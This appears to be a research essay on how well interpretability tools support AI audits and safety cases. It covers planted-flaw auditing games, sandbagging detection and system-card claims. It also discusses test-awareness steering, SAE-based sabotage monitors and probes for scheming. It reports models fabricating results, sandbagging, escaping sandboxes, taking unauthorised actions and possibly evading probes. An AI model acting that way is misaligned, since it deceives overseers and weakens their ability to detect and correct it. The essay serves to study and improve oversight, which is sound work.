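None of the best tools uses the model's internals. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

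In one case, an SAE did supply a good lead. With chat alone, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the tools that don't need access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing the expected test answers directly into code. The SAE pointed to something close, the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

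A bad lead can leave an auditor worse off than no lead. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditing agent investigated these confessions instead of continuing with methods that would have worked. Believing such a confession assumes that the steering vector really makes the model honest. An auditor who treats the confession as a lead will eventually discover that it is false, but only after wasting time on it.

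Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a normal model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI that did include normal models. A red team trained five models, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers among them. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

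After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

Interpretability did better relative to black-box methods in the sandbagging game than in AuditBench. Reading transcripts and varying prompts failed against sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model's answers, while deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. But double negatives also set off the probes, and the blue team didn't know which readings to trust. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, and found no strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result.

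Sandbagging is also hard to confirm. Anyone can check for flattery by reading a reply, but a low test score looks the same whether a model can't do better or is holding back. The red team could check with its password, but auditors of a real model don't have one. The best substitute was to train the model on one correct answer to a test question, which restored full performance in every sandbagger but sometimes improved the benign models too. If no outside check can settle whether a probe was right, auditors have to rely on the probe itself, so they again have to ask what it measures.

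### What system cards claim

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which reports its test results. Anthropic's cards include findings about its models' internals, and some of these are leads for further investigation. *Section 4b*, a reader's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and monitored them with SAE latents for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, the latents' labels included "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If such a latent is active on an innocent transcript, a person can read the transcript and dismiss the lead.

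Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation. An investigator agent based on Claude used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

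The transcript alone confirms that the report was false. The claim that the model knew it was false rests on the descriptions, and assumes that the activations represent something about the model's own conduct rather than, for example, the general fact that test notes of this kind are often made up. An instrumentalist could accept the claim as a prediction about the model's later behavior, such as that it will admit the fabrication when asked, and check whether it does.

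In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic makes a similar claim about reckless actions that the model sometimes takes for a user, reporting that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". This matters in practice to developers because a model that knowingly breaks a rule may need different training from one that hasn't understood the rule. But a lead is not enough to support the claim, since the reckless action confirms only that something went wrong, not what the model represented at the time.

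These cards also include claims that flaws are absent. The investigator agent's findings on Mythos 5.1 fell into ten patterns, including cases where the model represented a user as having approved an action that the user never asked for. Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns are "indicators of significant misalignment concerns". However, the agent examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. It could help explain known misbehaviour, but it did not search the released model for flaws that the monitoring had missed.

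Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging by having a language model grade 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, without using Mythos 5.1's internals. The grader found no sign that Mythos 5.1 was holding back. If the grader could recognise every case, this would be good evidence that sandbagging occurs in fewer than about 1% of such transcripts. But in AISI's game, reading transcripts failed to catch the sandbaggers.

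Other claims compare a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, finds "no new concerning alignment properties" and notes that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. Less than six weeks later, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Opus 5 may well have no new concerning properties, but that is less reassuring if the earlier models were riskier than Anthropic had thought.

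Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at low. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), bases its main safety claim on the best score so far in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. That comparison requires no assumptions about features, but the audit must work equally well on the models compared.

Two measures can disagree even about a simple difference. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models did. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite, and Anthropic decided that Petri was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects more broadly that most of the evaluators are Claude models too, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. A related model can still be a useful critic.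 The website allthings.how reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7, and that the review flagged open questions about awareness of testing.

### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Those questions concern the most important intervention in the cards, suppressing a direction that seems to represent being tested and then rerunning the tests. The suppression raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

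The results for later models vary. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model. For Opus 4.7, allthings.how reports a larger increase in deceptive behaviour than in earlier models and says Anthropic acknowledged that this needed further work. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the main behavioural audit of Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation. However, a model's behaviour can depend on recognising tests even if the model seldom mentions them, so counting mentions is a poor substitute for the experiment.

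To separate the effect of suppressing awareness from the side effects of any steering, researchers can repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length and compute

effect = misalignment rate with awareness suppressed − average rate with random vectors

If suppressing awareness gives 8% and random vectors give 2% on average, only 6 percentage points are due to the choice of direction. Researchers also need at least 19 random vectors, all with smaller effects than the awareness direction, to reach the usual 5% standard of evidence. This is because an awareness direction no different from a random one would still have the largest effect of 20 directions 1 time in 20. Reaching 1% takes at least 99 such vectors.

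Random vectors may also be too weak a control. In a space with 8,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√8000, or 0.01. A random vector therefore has little effect along any particular direction the model uses, so a model might still work when researchers disturb a random direction but fail when they disturb almost any concept that matters to the task. A stricter control would suppress other concepts active in the same tests, such as the name of the company in the scenario or the fact that the conversation is about money.

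Even an effect that passes both controls has more than one explanation. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 suggests that the model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, the same representation would be active when a real user attempts misuse, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is in deployment. thezvi remarks that this should be testable. Researchers could measure whether the representation is active on real attempts at misuse that contain no hint of a test. If it is, suppressing it doesn't reproduce how the model works in deployment.

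The 8% figure could also be too low. According to thezvi, steering reduced the suspicion of being tested that Opus 4.6 voiced, but in some cases it had little effect on unvoiced suspicion. A model that still recognises the test may keep behaving well. So 8% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a model would misbehave in deployment.

Awareness does not always improve behaviour, either. In some cases, Mythos 5.1's activations seemed to represent the environment as fake, and the model still took an unauthorised action. A model might do this because it treats the action as having no real consequences. Suppressing awareness could then reduce misbehaviour in some tests and increase it in others, so an average over many tests could show no change. Researchers should therefore report the results for each kind of test separately.

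The experiment requires more realism than following a lead does. Auditors who read the 8% as a forecast of behaviour in deployment have to believe that the direction represents being tested and that the model normally uses it for that purpose. They don't have to believe it is the only correct direction, or know the model's other features. An instrumentalist would instead ask for a track record, which developers could build by publishing the rates that steering predicts before they release a model, then comparing them with what their monitoring finds in real use.

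Such forecasts are becoming more valuable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. The improvement could be due to better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both, and Anthropic says that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Repeating the scenarios with test awareness suppressed in Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 would help to separate these explanations. If the rate for Mythos 5.2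 stayed near 3%, better behaviour would be the more likely explanation.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws are a good guide to a released model only if its natural flaws resemble them. AuditBench provides some evidence about how well a tool's success on some models predicts its success on others, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same 14 behaviours into models in different ways. In models that had learned the behaviours from documents and then received the weaker training against confessing, having the model continue raw text exposed 87% of the behaviours. An auditor who tested her tools only on those models might expect to find almost nine flaws in ten.

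Some models had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than about 2 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22%. Only the training method had changed, not the starting model or the behaviours. A natural flaw would probably differ from a planted one in more than the training method.

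A realist might hope that a model trained on examples to flatter uses the same feature as one that became a flatterer by accident. If so, a tool that reads the feature should work on both. But auditors can't establish that the models share a mechanism by showing that they behave alike. An instrumentalist would need a record of the tool's success on natural flaws, and for new models there may be none yet.

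We don't know whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier, since narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model directly to sandbag can make the sandbagging harder to detect, because the model doesn't have to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbags without such training might reveal it in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to auditors' methods. The detection rate from an auditing game could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural flaws.

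Natural flaws that developers have already found could provide a better test. One is the invented simulation in Mythos 5.1. Another appeared during external testing, when a partner saw the same model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic could mix a few such cases into a large set of ordinary transcripts, withhold any flags from behavioural monitoring, and count how many cases investigators find with and without descriptions of the activations. This test too might overestimate how well the tools work on unnoticed flaws, since it can include only flaws that someone has noticed.

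Finding most planted flaws doesn't show that an audit would find kinds that nobody thought to plant, and rare flaws are a problem even for a method that recognises every flaw it sees. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations. If a harmful action occurred in one of every 100,000 investigations, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^4,100 ≈ 4%

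The same rate in 10 million conversations with users would produce about 100 harmful actions. A model could deliberately act harmfully so rarely that a test before release would probably miss it, and Anthropic tests whether its models can do this. Looking inside the model could help if its activations contain some trace of the plan even when it isn't acting on it. Auditors would then have to decide whether to trust what they had read in the activations without any behaviour to confirm it.

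## Realist premises in safety cases that use interpretability

A safety case can rest on the argument that a dangerous plan would have shown up in a model's activations and that none did, without any behaviour to confirm this. The first sketch in Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) uses this argument. ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, a level of risk in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the sketch, a hypothetical developer wants to deploy a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to deceive its testers. The developer must show that the model will not sabotage the organisations that use it, undermine its overseers, or hide abilities and motives until deployment.

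Anthropic's sketch uses hypothetical evidence and assumes that experiments would go well, and Anthropic doesn't think any of its three sketches fully succeeds. Because the sketch assumes good results, we can use it to find hidden premises by asking what else would have to be true for its argument to hold, even if every experiment succeeded.

Anthropic says that the sketch "does not assume ontological reality of the SAE features". It also lists the reality of features as a limitation, because the method will probably work only if a consistent set of directions or circuits explains the model's reasoning well. These statements are compatible because a developer can use the method without deciding what features are, but it can detect dangerous reasoning only if that reasoning shows up in the features.

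### The steps of the argument

The developer trains dictionaries on every layer of the model and lists human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model, which has shown no worrying ability to commit sabotage, labels the latents. Researchers select the latents whose labels match the list, along with any that activate when they prompt or steer the model to misbehave, and inspect them by hand. They treat a latent for deception as a moderate concern, because one activation is unlikely to indicate much harm, and a latent for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" as a high concern.

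A monitor reads these latents during deployment. When a high-concern latent is active, the monitor ends the session, and researchers study the transcript if the user's agreement allows it. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The monitor can't show whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, so the developer runs the important tests in two versions. One begins by saying that the conversation is a test, and the other by saying that the model is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring it. In both versions, researchers steer with "truth" latents so that the model treats the opening statement as true. The developer hopes that the model is no better at dangerous tasks in the second version and that it never takes a chance to misbehave.

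To validate the method, the developer tests it on three model organisms. The developer hopes to find that latents of concern are active whenever an organism misbehaves and inactive in harmless situations, and that deactivating them stops the misbehaviour. A red team then makes more organisms and tries to get one through the whole procedure undetected.

The argument for monitoring is:

1. Any reasoning that leads to serious sabotage activates a high-concern latent.
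2. When such a latent is active, the monitor ends the session in time.
3. So the model cannot carry out serious sabotage.

The developer can check premise 2 by testing the monitoring software. Premise 1 is much harder to check, and it reintroduces some of the realist's theses.

### Harmful reasoning that activates no chosen latent

Premise 1 is the completeness thesis restricted to harmful reasoning, and it also needs part of the meaning thesis, because the latents have to respond to harmful plans in every context. It doesn't need uniqueness, since two developers could use different dictionaries that both catch every plan. Anthropic words the premise to avoid realism, claiming only that no highly concerning reasoning happens without triggering the chosen latents. But this claim still covers reasoning that nobody has observed, and it could be false for a model that causes harm without representing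 a plan. Anthropic also notes that whether a feature is harmful may depend on the circuit it is part of, in which case the developer would have to monitor circuits instead.

Adding more latents to the monitor makes premise 1 more likely to be true but causes more false alarms. In Anthropic's example, a latent for harmful intent is active when the model writes about Voldemort. If "a handful" of activations means five and the model has 10 million sessions, the developer can keep the model in service only if the monitor wrongly ends no more than about 1 session in 2 million.

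The ablation results seem to support premise 1, because deactivating the latents stopped the harm in all three organisms. Anthropic takes this as reassurance that the latents have a causal role in scheming. However, *Position* (Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, 2026) warns against inferring a claim about the whole mechanism from a successful intervention. Suppose a model can commit sabotage either by planning it or by a habit that involves no plan, and all three organisms plan. Deactivating the planning latents would stop all three, but not a deployed model with the habit. Deactivating latents might also stop sabotage by making the organism worse at everything, so researchers should check that it can still do its ordinary work.

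An instrumentalist can replace premise 1 with a measured detection rate, such as "the monitor ended 98% of the sessions in which organisms of these kinds attempted sabotage". This claim requires no assumptions about features, but it covers only the kinds of sabotage that researchers tested, and three organisms are too few to support a high rate even for those kinds.

### What three model organisms can show

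Let m be the method's miss rate, the share of the feared kinds of misalignment that it would fail to detect. If researchers draw three organisms at random from those kinds, the chance of detecting all three is (1 − m)³. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So after three detections in three organisms, the developer can be 95% confident only that the method misses less than about 63% of the feared kinds. More organisms lower the bound slowly:

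| Organisms tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The developer can't solve this problem by counting sessions. If each of the three organisms misbehaves 1,000 times and the latents are active every time, the 3,000 detections show that the method rarely misses misbehaviour by these organisms. They provide little information about a fourth model that misbehaves in another way, so the developer can't use them to claim a miss rate below 0.1% for other models.

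The bound also assumes that the organisms are a fair sample of the feared kinds of misalignment. In the sketch, researchers choose organisms that they "consider representative of the most plausible forms of malign AI". If they only know how to create kinds that the method detects, the method will catch all three organisms even if it misses many other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic accepts that real misalignment may arise through other mechanisms.

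A realist could object that the calculation requires too much evidence. A chemist who finds that three samples of pure gold melt at the same temperature doesn't need to melt another 296, because she knows that all gold has the same structure. If every scheming model has to use the same few features, three organisms could be enough. But that is a strong realist premise, and the sketch is supposed to work without it. Researchers could test the premise by training organisms to scheme in very different ways and checking whether interventions on the same features stop them all.

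The red team's organisms add to the sample. The red team knows the developer's method but not which latents the monitor uses, and it has to explain how each flaw could plausibly arise in training. These organisms may be harder to catch than a random sample, which would make the developer's successes more impressive. Anthropic's sketch assumes that the developer catches every organism, and Anthropic doesn't know what to conclude if the developer misses one and then improves its method. With one miss in ten rounds, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 39%. If the miss came in the first round and the developer counts only the nine rounds after the improvement, the bound is 28%. The developer can justify leaving out the first round because it tested a different method, but if it does this after every miss, its method may end up working only on this red team's organisms.

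### Learning the relevant features from enough data

The dictionary can't be used to detect a plan it has no latent for. To address this, the sketch has researchers estimate how many training examples it takes to give a model a backdoor, and how many times a feature has to appear before an SAE learns it. They then train the dictionary on enough of the model's original training data to include the required number of examples.

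For instance, suppose a backdoor takes 500 training examples to insert and an SAE needs 50 repetitions to learn its feature. A random 10% of the training data would include 50 of the examples on average, but about half of samples that size would include fewer. With 14%, the average is 70, and the chance of getting at least 50 is above 99%. Anthropic expects that deliberate backdoors need fewer examples than naturally occurring misalignment, so a dictionary that learns the features for backdoors should also learn those for natural misalignment.

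This argument assumes that the backdoor has a feature and that an SAE learns any feature that appears often enough in its training data. The second assumption is close to the completeness thesis, and it is doubtful given how much dictionaries vary with the random seed. Even with thousands of examples, an SAE might spread the backdoor over several latents with harmless labels. The number of examples needed may also differ between features, so researchers can't assume that a number measured on common features applies to a faint or curved one.

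The argument also depends on the smallest number of examples that could produce a backdoor, but experiments measure only how many the researchers' own attacks required. If a cleverer attacker needs 100 examples, a 14% sample would include about 14 of them. Some misalignment may not come from an identifiable set of examples, as when a model that learned to give bad car advice went on to recommend robbing a bank. Anthropic says missing features seem hard to deal with and that the experiment might require an unreasonable amount of data.

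Instead, an instrumentalist could plant backdoors using 100, 500 and 2,000 examples, run the complete method on each model, and report how often it detects them. This would measure detection directly, whether or not the SAE learned one feature per backdoor. It would be expensive because it requires training many models and dictionaries, and the results would apply only to similar backdoors.

### Labels that have to last

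Anthropic gives the developer two ways to validate the latents. In the one that takes less work, researchers train and label a single dictionary on the original model, before it learns to act as an assistant, and then use that dictionary on model organisms made from the original. This works only if each latent keeps its meaning through further training. That requirement is called measurement invariance, here between two versions of a model, and a realist could explain the invariance by saying that training changes how often a model uses its features without changing what they represent.

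In the other option, researchers train a new dictionary for each organism and repeat the whole selection process without knowing how the organism was trained. This is already an instrumentalist substitute, because it tests a procedure and doesn't require any latent to carry over from one model to the next. However, researchers must repeat the work, including the inspection by hand, for every model they want to deploy.

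Neither option deals with changes during a single session. Anthropic warns that a model's representations might shift over a long context, and the model could eventually reason strategically without activating the chosen latents. A developer could measure the detection rate separately for short and long sessions and end any session that exceeds the tested length. But this would rule out long autonomous tasks, which are part of why customers want capable models, until someone had tested the monitor on them.

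The latents could also lose their meaning if the model learned to keep them inactive. The developer in the sketch therefore never uses them in training. Anthropic argues that without such training, a model would need implausible abilities to hide its activations. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for such abilities. In one, researchers describe a probe to a model and tell it to evade the probe while doing an unrelated task. A model could deliberately fail this test, so in another, researchers train the model to evade some probes and check whether it can evade new ones. For example, they might train it to evade a probe for thoughts about the Golden Gate Bridge and test it on a probe for scheming.

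### Steering what the model takes to be true

The experiment with truth latents needs the causal role thesis and the meaning thesis for a small set of directions. Steering has to change whether the model treats a statement about its own situation as true, and the model's strategic behaviour has to depend on that. Otherwise the absence of a difference between the two versions means very little:

| Does steering change what the model takes to be true? | Does the model hide abilities when it thinks it is being tested? | Expected difference in performance |
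|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Better in the "deployment" version |
| Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | None, if it still recognises both versions as tests |
| No | No | None |

The developer wants to conclude that the second row is correct, but the last two rows predict the same result. To rule out those two rows, the sketch includes tests, in settings similar to the real experiment, of when the truth latents are active and how steering with them changes behaviour.

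If these tests rely on the model's stated beliefs, they may measure the wrong thing. For example, Anthropic's assessment of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations reports that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Its environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Steering a model until it says "this is a real conversation" might likewise change its statements without changing what its actions depend on.

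Anthropic acknowledges that steering may also produce activations so unusual that the model detects something strange or behaves abnormally. Even a model that is convinced it is in deployment may pass up a chance to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues point out that it might judge the chance not worth the risk of getting caught, or take only 1 good opportunity in 10,000.

An instrumentalist could test the steering on organisms that hide an ability only when they recognise a test. Suppose steering exposes the ability in 60% of them, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the real model is hiding something. If steering then finds no difference in the real model, and we ignore false alarms, the chance falls to

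(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

This requires no claim about what the model believes, but its conclusion is weaker than the sketch's, and it again relies on model organisms that resemble the real model. Researchers could also change the evidence in the transcript instead of the activations, as in the Mythos 5 experiment. They would then not need a truth latent, but a capable model may detect that the evidence is fake.

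### Probes in a case against scheming

Balesni and colleagues, who include researchers from Apollo Research, give interpretability a smaller part. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and break the risk down as

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can) × P(harm | will scheme)

They think a safety case should currently rely on the first and last terms, by showing that a model can't scheme or couldn't cause serious harm if it did. Evidence from activations would mainly help with the middle term. This evidence becomes important once a model can scheme without revealing it in its written reasoning.

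One proposal, from an appendix labelled speculative, is to collect the model's activations on descriptions of people or AI systems scheming, and of the same people or systems being honest. The difference between the two averages gives a "scheming" direction. If the model's activations rarely point in that direction during tests, and the exceptions show no worrying pattern, the developer concludes that the model probably isn't scheming.

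The main assumption is that a direction for other people's scheming will also detect the model's own. A realist could defend this by saying that the model uses the same feature to represent both. But Balesni and colleagues recognise that the direction might only detect that the model is thinking about deception. They also lack confirmed examples of genuine scheming to test it on. Researchers could train a model to scheme and compare its activations with the original's, but if the original was already scheming, the difference wouldn't represent scheming.

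The proposed solution is close to instrumentalism. Researchers would use the same recipe to build directions for many other behaviours, train models to show those behaviours, and count how often the recipe detects them. If it worked for 45 behaviours out of 50, they would have some reason to trust it for scheming. But scheming may be the exception, because a scheming model would have a motive to avoid detection and most of the other models would not.

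### Putting the premises in writing

Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose premises like these. They borrow the idea of an identification assumption from economics, where it means a condition that must hold for data to support a causal claim. For SAEs, they list the assumptions that the dictionary recovers the model's true features, that these features don't break down into simpler ones, that each feature stands for one concept, and that no feature with a causal role is missing. They want papers to state such assumptions in a numbered section, test them or say what evidence would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

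They examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated section of this kind, although six discussed some assumptions. Eight used a measure of success at least partly in place of the assumptions needed for the causal claim. This is limited evidence, because they chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them. Two people then classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but they read only abstracts and basic details, which don't show what sections a paper has.

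Their list also includes assumptions that some safety claims don't need. They argue that researchers can't justifiably attribute behaviour to individual features if no dictionary is the correct one. But Anthropic's sketch doesn't need its latents to be the simplest units or the only correct ones. So a developer should list the assumptions its own claim requires.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader objection, that too many AI safety cases argue a model is safe because the developer couldn't find a problem before deployment. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, not just because test flights succeed. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards from the start, reduce them at every stage, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

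This criticism applies to most of the sketch, which looks for problems in a finished model. It applies less to the rule against training on the latents, which affects development, and to the plan for withdrawing the model. Keeping a log of hazards would make somebody responsible for a hazard such as "the monitor may fail in long sessions" and encourage developers to add protections that don't depend on features, but it would not make the latents more reliable. However, engineers can design safe aircraft partly because they know why metal cracks, and AI developers have no comparable understanding of why a model would start to scheme.

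In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) offer a way to handle premises that may not be literally true. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a deliberate simplification that helps people understand something. An underground map, for instance, gets distances wrong but shows clearly where to change trains. A safety case may use such simplifications if it identifies them and shows that they are true enough for the decision.

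This suits an instrumentalist well. The claim that the latents are the model's concepts could be true enough for choosing which transcripts to read but not for certifying that a model will never commit sabotage. The developer would have to say which decision the claim is meant to support and give evidence that the simplification won't lead to the wrong decision.

Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to keep a register of what she doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive who needs only an SAE's measured detection rate doesn't have to know how its training algorithm works. But if the model will run for days and she doesn't know whether the monitor works in long sessions, she has to find out, have good reason to trust someone who knows, or decline to approve the model. The register can include only gaps that someone has noticed. Barrett and colleagues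 applied this method to two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them on anyone, so we don't know whether the tests would work in practice.

### Interpretability in developers' risk reports

The published reports on real models rely on interpretability much less than the sketch does. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the report used no interpretability or other white-box methods. It was practice for reports on more capable models, and Anthropic (2025) noted that its policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4.

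Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says the team called its document a risk report because the term "safety case" implies, in other industries, a level of rigour that AI safety hasn't reached. The team had hoped to make three separate arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that people would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough alone, so the team described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and combined a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely. Bowman says the team also learned from writing the report how an interpretability method they hadn't prioritised could have strengthened part of the argument.

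Interpretability played a limited role in the next reports. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a subsection on exploratory interpretability under the claim that the model couldn't have undermined its alignment assessment. The same section covers the model's reliability on complex tasks, its awareness of tests, and exercises with model organisms. In its review of the report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a claim that lists interpretability alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. If the interpretability findings were wrong, the argument would be weaker but would still have the other evidence.

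Seth and Sankarapu analysed seven governance instruments in detail, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and judged that the evidence each one accepts generally requires only behavioural tests, or tests and documentation. They call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproducibly check it or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A claim based on latents would be fragile by this standard if the developer didn't let outsiders examine the activations, even if the latents were perfectly accurate.

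The definition of misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a strong realist element. It describes misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), where "latent" means hidden. Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Anthropic adds that such understanding may require interpretability tools that don't exist yet, and that a computation can be misaligned even if the output looks harmless.

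A realist about computations can accept this definition without believing in a single correct list of features. An instrumentalist might doubt that even full understanding would always settle whether a computation was a plan to deceive or a habit with the same effects.

Most of the report's argument doesn't depend on settling this. One of its central claims is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because they do badly on tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. thezvi mentions evidence from natural language autoencoders only in passing, as some reassurance that models aren't recognising the tests and deliberately doing badly. thezvi also notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the report's other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities, and expects the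 claim that they lack them to become less true over time. If that happens, future reports will need more evidence from activations, and Anthropic will have to defend, for a real model, premises like those in its 2024 sketch.
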